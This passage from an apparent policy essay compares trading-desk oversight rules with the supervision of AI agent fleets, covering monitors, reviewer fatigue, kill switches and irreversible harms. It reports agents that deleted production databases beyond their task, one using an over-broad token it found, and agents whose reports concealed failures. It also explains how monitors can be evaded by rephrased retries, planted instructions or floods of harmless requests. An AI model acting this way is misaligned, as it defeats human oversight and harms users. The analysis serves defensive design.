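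This removes much of the burden of false alarms, but each retry gives the monitor another chance to miss a harmful action. Anthropic's system calls in the user after three blocks in a row. If the monitor had an independent 10% chance of missing a harmful action on each attempt, an agent that tried three times would have a 27% chance of getting it through. The real figure may be lower, because Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and a monitor that recognises an action once will often recognise it again. But an agent under an attacker's control would have no reason to follow that instruction, and could rephrase the request each time.

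### Monitors that can read

Supporters of these monitors can fairly reply that a language model can check the content of messages, which an alarm based on prices and volumes cannot. It can read an e-mail and its attachment and flag that a list of home addresses shouldn't go to a supplier, without any record of how many e-mails the company's agents normally send.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked the action because of where the report was going. An alarm on volume or a limit on the number of uploads would have missed it, because the report was the same size in both places and a single upload is not unusual.

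This improves on the trading model, and the experiment with planted commands suggests that such monitors can detect obvious danger more reliably than people approving one request after another. But they must also determine whether the user has agreed to the dangerous action. In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it has tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but has not found a fix that does more good than harm. An accounts department would face the same ambiguity if an employee asked an agent to sort out the duplicate suppliers without saying whether it could delete any.

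The monitor may also lack the information it needs. A monitor built like Anthropic's would receive an agent's request to change a supplier's bank details, but not the e-mail containing the new account number, because a tool returned it. The monitor couldn't check whether the number matched the e-mail or whether the sender's address looked suspicious. The company could let the monitor read the e-mail, but then a thief could write instructions for the monitor as well as for the agent. Anthropic also found that its classifier performed worse on a set of real mistakes when it received the agent's messages and the tools' replies.

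Trębacz and colleagues are similarly cautious about OpenAI's monitor. In tests, they found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect such monitors to provide firm guarantees. They also say it offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act where it isn't monitored.

Some of these gaps close when the company replaces a judgement with a rule. Anthropic has designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending confidential data outside the organisation, and lets companies add others that employees can't override. A language model still has to recognise when the rule applies, but it no longer has to decide whether the user agreed. A company could also hold every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier, which would need no judgement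 from a model. Employees get more work back as the company handles more actions this way. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, although the testers it hired approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

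## The people who watch: from a trader in charge to one supervisor of many agents

Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires two sets of people to monitor each trading algorithm in real time. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm, and the other is the firm's risk management function or a separate risk control function set up for the purpose. An outside company may do this second job, but whoever does it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The trader usually knows the strategy best, but also has the strongest interest in keeping it running.

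Monitoring staff must respond in good time and take remedial action where necessary, which can mean an orderly withdrawal from the market. Article 16(4) also requires the firm to make them available at all times to regulators, venues and clearing members, and to test its contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours. These contacts matter because an outsider sometimes notices a fault first. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, an exchange discovered in May 2021 that Citigroup was generating about 600 orders a second in a single share. A software bug had disabled the control that should have detected the duplicates, so Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert. Its technicians cancelled the original order 18 minutes after the exchange noticed, by which time the algorithm had generated 1,066,493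 smaller orders.

Article 3 requires a firm to employ enough staff with the skills to manage its algorithms. It doesn't specify how many algorithms one person may supervise.

### One figure for hundreds of orders

A trader can follow many algorithms because software can combine their thousands of orders into the desk's positions, its profit or loss, and a list of breached limits. If the desk starts ten more algorithms, its positions may grow, but the trader still reads roughly the same few figures.

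Citigroup's $444bn error in May 2022 shows how much a person can learn from one of these figures. According to the FCA, the trader opened a screen of the desk's market exposure at 09:07, 11 minutes after placing the orders. The trader expected the desk to be about $1.1bn long, meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead it was $800m short, and the short position was concentrated in European shares and growing quickly. Citigroup was by then selling hundreds of different shares, but the trader could tell something was wrong without looking at any individual order.

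The 200 agents in the accounts department have no equivalent figure. Software can report how many invoices they handled and how much they paid, but it counts the e-mail that discloses 40 home addresses as one e-mail sent, so a supervisor has to read the agents' e-mails to find the disclosure.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer has to read: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the details it passed to them, its exchanges with other components and its output. The overseer also has to keep the agent's goal and earlier actions in mind at each decision. For one alert about a supplier's new bank account, a supervisor might open the supplier's e-mail, compare the account number with the one in the tool call, check the sender's address against older messages and see whether the agent has already scheduled a payment.

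Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, also distinguishes automated trading systems, which execute strategies that analysts have defined in advance, from agents, which work out a course of action while they run. Foster accepts that systems that learn blur this distinction. A trader whose algorithm should buy shares in small orders over a day knows roughly what it should do next, but an agent's supervisor has to figure out what the agent is trying to do before judging whether it is doing so properly.

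An agent could briefly summarize its own work to save a lot of reading, but the summary would come from the system under supervision. A trading position comes from records of executed orders, which the firm can compare with the venue's records. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. The company could instead build the summary from its tool gateway's log. This summary would reliably show which calls the agents made, but not whether the attachment was the right one.

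### Twenty hours of alerts

The monitor in the earlier example raised about 600 alerts a day, about five of them real. If a supervisor needs two minutes for each alert, reading them all takes 20 hours. The department's three supervisors have 24 working hours a day between them, so each would have 80 minutes left for everything else.

With Anthropic's published error rates, the department would get about 245 alerts a day, which would take roughly eight hours to read. If a sandbox kept most harmless actions away from the original monitor, as in OpenAI's sample, there would be about 48 alerts, which would take just over an hour and a half. The workload for the same 200 agents therefore varies more than tenfold with the monitor's accuracy and the number of actions it has to check. Doubling the fleet to 400 agents doing the same work would double the number of alerts.

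These calculations assume that a supervisor reads the last alert of the day as carefully as the first. One failure that Reid and colleagues expect when many agents work together is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### A simulation of a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose attention runs out. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Simple rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Software then allowed every action below a chosen score and sent the rest to the reviewer, who was also a piece of software:

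r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance then falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and counted the dangerous actions that got through because the software allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

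| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions getting through at that share | Dangerous actions getting through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was less safe in all three cases than letting the software decide some itself. With a capacity of 25, it let through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% when the software decided about a third.

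No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. It shows that more review can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but not that people actually tire this way. The high percentages also reflect the difficult set of actions, so they aren't an estimate for ordinary office work.

The result also depends on the order of the requests. In Turan's formula, a harmless request reduces safety only when it comes before a dangerous one. If the reviewer took the highest risk scores first, each extra request would go to the end of the queue, where it could not distract from a riskier one. The reviewer would still have at least a 20% chance of catching it if it was dangerous, so under this formula sending everything would never reduce safety. The accounts department could sort its alerts this way when they concern actions already taken. It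 has less freedom when agents are waiting for approval, because each delay holds up an invoice.

A loss at Citigroup in May 2018 shows why monitoring systems need to sort alerts. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same block of about 3.5 million shares at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring desk split the purchase in two and got the first part into the closing auction. It didn't see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction was over, and the bank lost $2.7m. The PRA found that the monitoring system neither ranked alerts by size nor linked related orders, so staff worked through the alerts in sequence.

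An attacker can tire a reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, and the reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring. If the software sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero. A thief could try this on the accounts department by sending dozens of invoices with trivial oddities before the one with the new bank account. This would not work on a hard limit, because software checks every order the same way.

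If each of the department's supervisors had a capacity of 50 and read 200 alerts a day in random order, Turan's formula implies that they would catch just under half of the harmful actions the monitor flagged, stopping about 2.6 of 5.4 a day. With 48 alerts a day in total, each supervisor would read 16 and miss none. The true figures could be very different, since Turan does not measure how quickly people tire when reviewing agents' actions and leaves that to future research.

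Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer and label the 125 actions in each role. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because a model played every role, the gap is weak evidence of how far real employees would differ. But it illustrates a problem that money limits avoid, since traders can't disagree about whether $8m exceeds a $5m limit.

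### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones, which is much better evidence that people stop reading.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when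 something needs correcting.

This is close to how a trader works, and it complicates Mitchell and colleagues' argument that long use of agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. If users stopped paying attention, they should interrupt less. However, users who no longer approve each step have to interrupt to correct mistakes they would previously have prevented by refusing, so the rate could rise even if nobody became more vigilant. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 17% of a large sample of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's figures don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

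Claude Code's users were also supervising their own work, and a programmer who has just described a task has a fair idea of what the agent should be doing. But the accounts supervisors would be intervening in the work of 200 agents without having seen the invoices those agents were handling.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built. It estimated that 73% had some human involvement and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

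An irreversible-action rate of 0.8% is reassuring for a single agent but less so for a fleet. At 144,000 tool calls an hour, it would mean about 1,150 irreversible actions an hour, far more than three supervisors could check. The accounts department's rate could well be higher, because its agents write to suppliers all day, while nearly half of Anthropic's sample came from software engineering. A model classified each call from its context, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the result later. The data also end in early 2026, before automatic approval became Claude Code's default, so the share of sessions without manual approval has probably risen.

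### Who noticed Citigroup's error

Trading firms have the same trouble with tired and distracted people. The FCA and PRA notices on Citigroup's 2022 error let us compare the controls that needed a person to act with those that didn't. Only the PRA notice states how many of the trader's warnings were hard blocks and the total number of alerts about suspended orders.

| Control | Who or what had to act | What happened |
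|---|---|---|
| Hard limits of $2bn and 200 million shares per order | Software | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248bn |
| Pop-up with 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks | Trader | Overrode all the warnings that allowed it |
| Final confirmation showing a total of $196bn | Trader | Clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Software | Rejected 7 orders worth $7bn |
| 284 alerts about orders above $25m | Desk covering for absent colleagues | Did not escalate them |
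| Four controls on orders already executing | Software | Suspended 242 orders worth $163bn |
| Independent monitoring team | Team members | Sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled |
| Screen of the desk's total exposure | Trader | Noticed the error and cancelled the remaining orders |

Software stopped or suspended about $418bn of the $444bn. The warnings to people did not stop any of it, although all except the last team's e-mail appeared in time.

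The trader had some excuse, because a data feed had failed. The field that normally showed the basket's value multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. It displayed −58 million, which looked like the $58m sale the trader had intended. The order triggered Citigroup's warning for baskets above $100m, but the message was at the bottom of the list of 711, and because of the missing data it showed only that the total could not be found. Even so, the final confirmation displayed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

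Familiarity with such warnings probably contributed. In November 2020, another trader on the desk had closed a similar pop-up and later said that traders got it often. An internal audit that August had found that nobody checked whether traders were right to override such warnings. Citigroup therefore had no record of how often its staff dismissed them without good reason.

The people monitoring the trader did no better. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave for a British bank holiday, and the desk covering for it usually monitored orders from outside clients. The covering desk received the 284 alerts within six seconds and escalated none of them. When European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. Citigroup had created a separate team for independent monitoring in 2018, but that team's system filtered out 226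 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup responded to the error largely by tightening its hard limits. Within two weeks it had capped the whole basket at $4bn and cut the limit on a single order from $2bn to $250m. The accounts department could likewise set hard limits on an agent's payments to compensate for inattentive supervisors, but not on its e-mails, where it would have to rely on the supervisors' attention.

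### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that processes invoices probably would not. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

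This duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, October 2026 version).

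Article 14 addresses human weakness more explicitly than RTS 6. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But the traders at Citigroup could have known about this bias and still faced a pop-up with 711 warnings. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that such frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do without considering whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

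The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires these people to be independent of the manager who benefits from the system, as RTS 6 does, or sets a deadline for alerts. Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. If the accounts department applied that standard to its 600 alerts, reading them would take 40 hours of staff time a day.

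### Who should supervise the accounts fleet, and how many agents

The independence rule can apply to agents almost unchanged, because it concerns who reports to whom. If an accounts department uses agents to process invoices, its head wants the work done quickly and cheaply, so somebody outside the department should also monitor the agents and be able to pause them without the head's permission. Many users now monitor the same agents they rely on to get their work done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these users must pursue their own goals while judging whether the agent's actions are safe.

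Citigroup's case shows that an independent supervisor needs more than a separate reporting line. The supervisor must also see the unfiltered alerts and have a say in what the filter removes. Regularly checking a sample of approved requests would show whether the accounts staff were reading them. Citigroup's auditors found that this check was missing.

The trading practice of naming a responsible person also carries over to AI agents. If the bank notices one evening that 30 payments are going to the same new account, it needs to reach an employee who can stop them. The company could name one person for each group of agents, with a deputy who knows the work, and occasionally test the phone number. This would cost little compared with the fleet.

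The number of algorithms a trader can follow is no guide to how many agents a supervisor can follow, because it depends on figures that can be added together. The company has to find its own ratio of agents to supervisors. It could start by putting harmless copies of dangerous requests into the queue, much as Anthropic did with its planted commands, and seeing when supervisors begin to miss them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. In the accounts department, supervisors could spend part of each week processing invoices by hand.

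Suppose the tests show that a supervisor can read 40 alerts a day carefully before starting to miss things. Three supervisors can then handle 120. With the monitor that raises 600 alerts a day for 200 agents, the department could run only 40 agents, or about 13 per supervisor. With the sandbox that reduces the alerts to 48, the same three people could supervise 500 agents, or about 167 each, provided the sandbox lets no harmful action bypass the monitor.

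## Stopping agents, undoing their actions and paying for the damage

A supervisor who discovers that an algorithm or agent is doing damage has to stop it and then deal with what it has already done, which trading rules treat as separate jobs. A trading firm first uses its kill functionality, which cancels orders that have not yet executed. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6, the kill functionality must cover orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. Compliance staff must have direct access to it or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

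Suppose an algorithm has sent orders to buy 100,000 shares at $20 each, and the firm has already bought 60,000 of them when a trader uses the kill functionality. This cancels the remaining orders, worth $800,000, but the firm still owns 60,000 shares that cost it $1.2m. If it sells them at $19.50, it loses $30,000. It could instead hedge them with a position that gains when the shares fall, such as a short position in an index that usually moves with them. If it simply keeps the shares, it avoids selling in a hurry but bears any further fall in the price. Knight Capital's $460m loss and Citigroup's $48m loss both came from executed trades, which kill functionality doesn't reverse.

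Cancelling an algorithm's orders doesn't stop it from sending new ones, so Article 14 requires separate arrangements for shutting the algorithm down and for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. The firm must also have a policy on using the kill functionality, and must review and test all these arrangements every year.

Under Article 14(3), the shutdown must not create disorderly trading conditions. A firm that sells all its unwanted shares at once can push down the price for everyone else. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market in which many agents sold their shares automatically after a 3% loss. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold, and the price collapsed by more than half after 400 of 450 price shocks. Wang and Saxena recommend that an agent that breaches its loss limit should stop trading and keep its position.

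### When a venue cancels executed trades

Trading venues can sometimes cancel trades after they execute. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, according to the joint report by the SEC and the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all these trades as clearly erroneous. In the EU, MiFID II requires venues to be able to cancel, vary or correct transactions in exceptional cases.

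This power is narrow. An investor who sold at half the earlier price in 2010 had to accept the loss because the drop was smaller than the 60% threshold. Cancelling a trade can also hurt the other party. If someone bought shares at $8 during the crash and resold them at $20, cancelling only the purchase would leave that person owing shares they no longer had.

No authority has a similar power to undo agents' actions in general. A bank may return a payment and a website may remove a post, but each decides for itself, and nobody can take back an e-mail that a supplier has already read.

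### Undoing, offsetting and compensating

Undoing an action restores the earlier state of affairs, as when an exchange cancels a trade. Offsetting leaves the action in place and adds another that cancels its effect, as when a firm sells shares it bought by mistake. Compensation leaves the harm in place and pays the person who suffered it. The accounts department would have different remedies for different mistakes:

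| Mistake | Undo | Offset | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading firm buys 300 unwanted shares | Only if the venue cancels the trade | Sell 300 shares at the current price | Money covers the firm's loss |
| An agent pays the wrong supplier $6,000 | Only if the bank or supplier returns it | Deduct it from that supplier's next invoice | Money covers the loss |
| An agent deletes the supplier table | Restore it from a backup | Re-enter records from old invoices | Money covers the extra work |
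| An agent e-mails 40 home addresses to a supplier | Impossible | No opposite action exists | Money helps the employees but the supplier still has the addresses |

Trading firms deal with unwanted trades mainly by offsetting them, which means making the opposite trade. This works because shares of the same kind are interchangeable, so a firm that bought 300 can sell any 300 to any willing buyer. Kill functionality can be limited to unexecuted orders because the firm can offset the executed ones. A company that copies only the kill functionality for its AI agents gets much less protection, because some of the agents' completed actions have no opposite action that would undo them.

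### Stopping 200 agents in mid-task

Suppose the accounts supervisor learns at 3 p.m. that several agents have accepted forged bank details, and decides to stop all 200 agents. The fleet makes 40 tool calls a second, so if the supervisor takes 30 seconds to find the right control, another 1,200 calls will go through.

The stop should not depend on the agents' cooperation. A message telling an agent to stop has no effect until the model processes it, and even then the model might not comply with it. One trading system that Wang and Saxena examined took more than four minutes to reach a decision. They recommend a separate "fast path", in which simple software freezes an agent's activity without waiting for the model. In the accounts department, the tool gateway could serve as the fast path by refusing every further call.

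The gateway can't stop work that the agents have already handed to other systems, such as a database import of 3,000 records or a file of payments that a bank is processing. Someone has to cancel each job in the system running it, which requires a list of the jobs each agent has started.

Sub-agents can also keep working after their parent stops, particularly if they have their own passwords. A stopped agent may start again if another program is set to restart it whenever it fails. To stop the whole group, the company has to tie the sub-agents' permissions to the parent's and switch off any program that restarts the agents.

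Stopping the agents will leave some records half changed. One agent may have entered a supplier's new bank details but not yet written to confirm them, and another may have marked an invoice as paid without scheduling the payment. Databases can prevent some of this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction in the company's database can't include an e-mail or a payment at the bank. If 50 of the 200 agents stop in the middle of an invoice and an employee needs ten minutes to sort out each invoice, the cleanup takes more than eight hours.

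The company can do little about a message that has already gone out except send a correction. By then, a supplier's agent may have acted on the original, for example by shipping goods.

Stopping the fleet also delays useful work. If the agents handle 2,000 invoices an hour, a two-hour stop delays 4,000 invoices, although perhaps only ten contain forged details. A supervisor who knows this may hesitate while the damage continues. The company could make the decision easier with a partial stop that blocks only changes to bank details and payments to new accounts. A trading firm can likewise cancel a single algorithm's orders.

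Restarting an agent is also risky, because an agent that can't tell whether it scheduled a payment before the stop might schedule it again. If every payment carries the invoice number, the payment software can reject the duplicate. Under RTS 6, a firm's plans should similarly cover resuming trading as well as shutting it down.

### What agent products offer

There is little published evidence on how well current agent products can be stopped. The 2025 AI Agent Index found several agents with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms on which the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. An agent may have an undocumented stop function, but a supervisor needs to know how to use it in an emergency.

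Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. Because the figure combines the two, it doesn't show how many banks lacked a kill switch. It also covers AI models in general, many of which only produce estimates and have no actions to stop.

Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 academic designs for trading agents described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. This is better evidence of researchers' priorities than of how commercial products work. Seven of the designs came with published code, and none of that code could send a real order.

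### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database that the company's customers relied on, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing.

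A post on the blog of Railway, the company that hosted the database, describes what happened (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's account, far more than the work required. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The deletion also affected PocketOS's backups, which then appeared to be unavailable. PocketOS initially believed that its latest recoverable backup was three months old.

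Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete and reproduces a 27 April message in which the founder of PocketOS thanked God for it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss", but the founder, who had complained publicly about the deletion, is a better witness to the recovery.

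The recovery undid the deletion but could not restore the time PocketOS's customers lost during the outage, which the OECD summary puts at 30 hours.

Other companies have been less fortunate. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Another agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season, destroying months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). All three agents took the same kind of action, but whether their owners could undo it depended on what copies existed, which a check on the command alone would not reveal.

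### Making actions wait

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to commands from programs. Railway says an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data in a single exchange (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab summarises the principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

This gives a deletion the waiting period that many trading orders have naturally. A company can add a similar wait to other actions, including some that nobody could undo. For example, the accounts department could hold every outgoing e-mail for ten minutes. If the agents send 600 an hour, about 100 are waiting at any time, and a supervisor can cancel them all.

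A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. PocketOS would almost certainly have noticed within 48 hours that its whole database was gone. An e-mail with the wrong attachment is much easier to miss, so the ten-minute delay would achieve little unless a monitor checked the waiting messages. The delay must also apply to every route. Railway's dashboard already had one, but the agent used the interface without it.

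### Why agents have no counterpart to capital

Financial firms also hold capital, money that absorbs the losses they fail to prevent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can play the same role for harm by agents. Capital works partly because it is measured in the same unit as the losses it covers, and the kinds of harm in their harm vector have no common unit.

Capital also absorbs losses additively. If ρ(X) is the capital that a risky position X requires and the firm adds m dollars of cash, then

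ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

If a position requires $10m of capital and the firm adds $4m in cash, it needs $6m more. Each dollar covers a dollar of loss, whatever the cause. Companies that run agents rely instead on "containment", which includes human review, backups, narrower permissions and kill switches. A company can't use spare reviewers as backups, and most controls probably have diminishing returns. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, extra review at first reduced the bad-case financial loss by $4,056 per unit, but by only $589 per unit once there was already a lot of review. They chose the parameters for illustration.

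Their most important point is that holding money in reserve does not help reverse every kind of harm. A reserve makes sense for financial losses because later gains can make up for them, but it cannot undo the disclosure of 40 home addresses to a supplier.

A reserve would still be useful after such a leak, because the company could pay for employees to move or take security measures. Nagaraj and Lee are right that this doesn't reverse the disclosure, but the employees would be worse off if the company couldn't compensate them. Requiring capital is therefore still partly justified. It ensures that victims get paid, although it doesn't limit the harm as it limits the damage from a trading loss.

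### The theorem that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that, in their model, only prevention can bring irreversible harm down to an acceptable level. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst episodes. At a level τ of 99%, this is the average over the worst 1%. If p is the probability of an irreversible catastrophe in an episode and θ is the least that one can cost, then without prevention

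expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

In the example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in 0.59% of episodes under the worst conditions considered. Out of 10,000 episodes, the worst 1% is 100 episodes, and 59 of these contain a catastrophe. The average loss over those 100 is therefore at least 59% of $50,000, or $29,500, while the firm tolerates an average of only $2,500. The simulated average was $147,979, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. The cheapest acceptable combination of controls made about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible, even though prevention was the most expensive control per unit.

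The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action and that nothing can repair the harm afterwards. The first assumption holds when review only raises an alarm after an e-mail has been sent, but a check that runs before the agent's call reaches the e-mail system can stop the e-mail. Pre-trade controls and the monitors on coding agents also run before the action.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q, the minimum shrinks to (1 − q) times its original value. Anthropic's monitor caught 83% of a small set of real mistakes by coding agents. If it did equally well here, the minimum would fall from $29,500 to about $5,000, twice the $2,500 the firm tolerates. Reaching the firm's limit would take a catch rate of at least 91.5%, or about 98.3% starting from the simulated figure. Review can therefore replace prevention in this example,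 but only if it catches a larger share of mistakes than that monitor did.

Prevention has a greater advantage when a firm runs more episodes. In a separate simulation, Nagaraj and Lee did allow review to block catastrophes, but about 6.6 in 10,000 episodes still contained one that got through, however much review the firm added. At a million episodes a year, that is about 660 irreversible catastrophes. The rate is illustrative, but any check that misses a fixed share of harmful actions will miss more of them as the fleet grows.

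Nagaraj and Lee's definition of prevention includes a permission that the agent can't hold and a separate path outside the agent that requires its own authorisation. By that definition, the accounts department practises prevention if it holds every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier. But the employee is a reviewer and can make mistakes. The theorem's result applies fully only where the action is impossible, and human approval falls somewhere between that and an ordinary check.

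The theorem is therefore a good argument for controls that act before execution, though it gives little reason to reject review itself. Among trading controls, it supports pre-trade limits over real-time alerts and kill functionality. A later chapter of the paper extends the result to controls that operate while agents run, but again under the assumption that these controls can't affect how often irreversible events happen.

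Removing a dangerous ability altogether sometimes causes little inconvenience. The latest version of Prisma's database management software, which many developers use, no longer has the command that resets a database, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). Few developers need to reset a live database, so they lose little. But an agent with a token like the one at PocketOS could still delete the volume through the hosting provider. Removing the ability to send e-mail would disrupt the accounts department far more, because its agents need to write to suppliers.

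### Is trading reversible?

Wang and Saxena seem to contradict Nagaraj and Lee, because they class trading among the domains in which agents' actions are hardest to reverse. They rate seven domains on irreversibility, based on their own reading of the literature:

| Domain | Irreversibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | High | An executed order settles before a person can review it |
| Healthcare | High | Nobody can take back an administered drug |
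| Cryptocurrency | High | Transfers on a blockchain are final |
| Scientific laboratories | High | Nobody can undo a synthesised compound or a physical hazard |
| Software engineering | Medium | Developers can roll back a release but not a leaked password |
| Law | Medium | Lawyers can correct a filing but may still face sanctions |
| Payments and commerce | Medium | Card companies can reverse some payments, but many transfers are final |

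On this rating, an accounts department looks safer than a trading desk. The disagreement mostly disappears if we separate undoing an action from offsetting it or compensating for the loss. Wang and Saxena ask whether anyone can undo the action, which is usually impossible for an executed trade. Nagaraj and Lee ask whether money can later make up for the loss, and for the firm that traded, it can. A trade is therefore hard to undo but easy to offset, while a leaked password or home address is hard to undo and impossible to offset.

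Wang and Saxena's rating does reflect a cost missing from the firm's own accounts. If a faulty agent halves a share price, other investors may sell at the bottom, and the agent's owner can't restore their savings by buying the shares back.

A single rating for each domain also hides large differences between actions. Software engineering gets a "medium" because it includes releases that developers can easily roll back as well as password leaks that they can't reverse. A company would do better to rate each tool separately and put its strictest checks on the few actions that it can neither undo nor offset.

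Wang and Saxena rate domains on six properties, including irreversibility, and only trading scores high on all six. Payments are the only domain rated low for how far safety depends on the model alone, because transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks apply to every payer, human or agent. This fits the accounts department, where payments already have controls that an agent can't override but e-mails usually lack them.

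### Which losses insurers will cover

If a company can neither undo nor offset a harm, the only remedy left is to pay compensation, which a company would normally insure against. Until recently, insurance policies rarely mentioned AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy might cover a data breach that involved an AI system, and a policy for technology companies might cover a software error. Insurers now want their policies to state whether they cover AI. Some policies include it, but more exclude it.

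In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). General liability policies typically cover libel, so a company with this exclusion might itself have to pay for the damage from an agent's defamatory blog post. Jones Day says cyber or property policies may still cover business interruption caused by AI, which could include an outage like the one at PocketOS.

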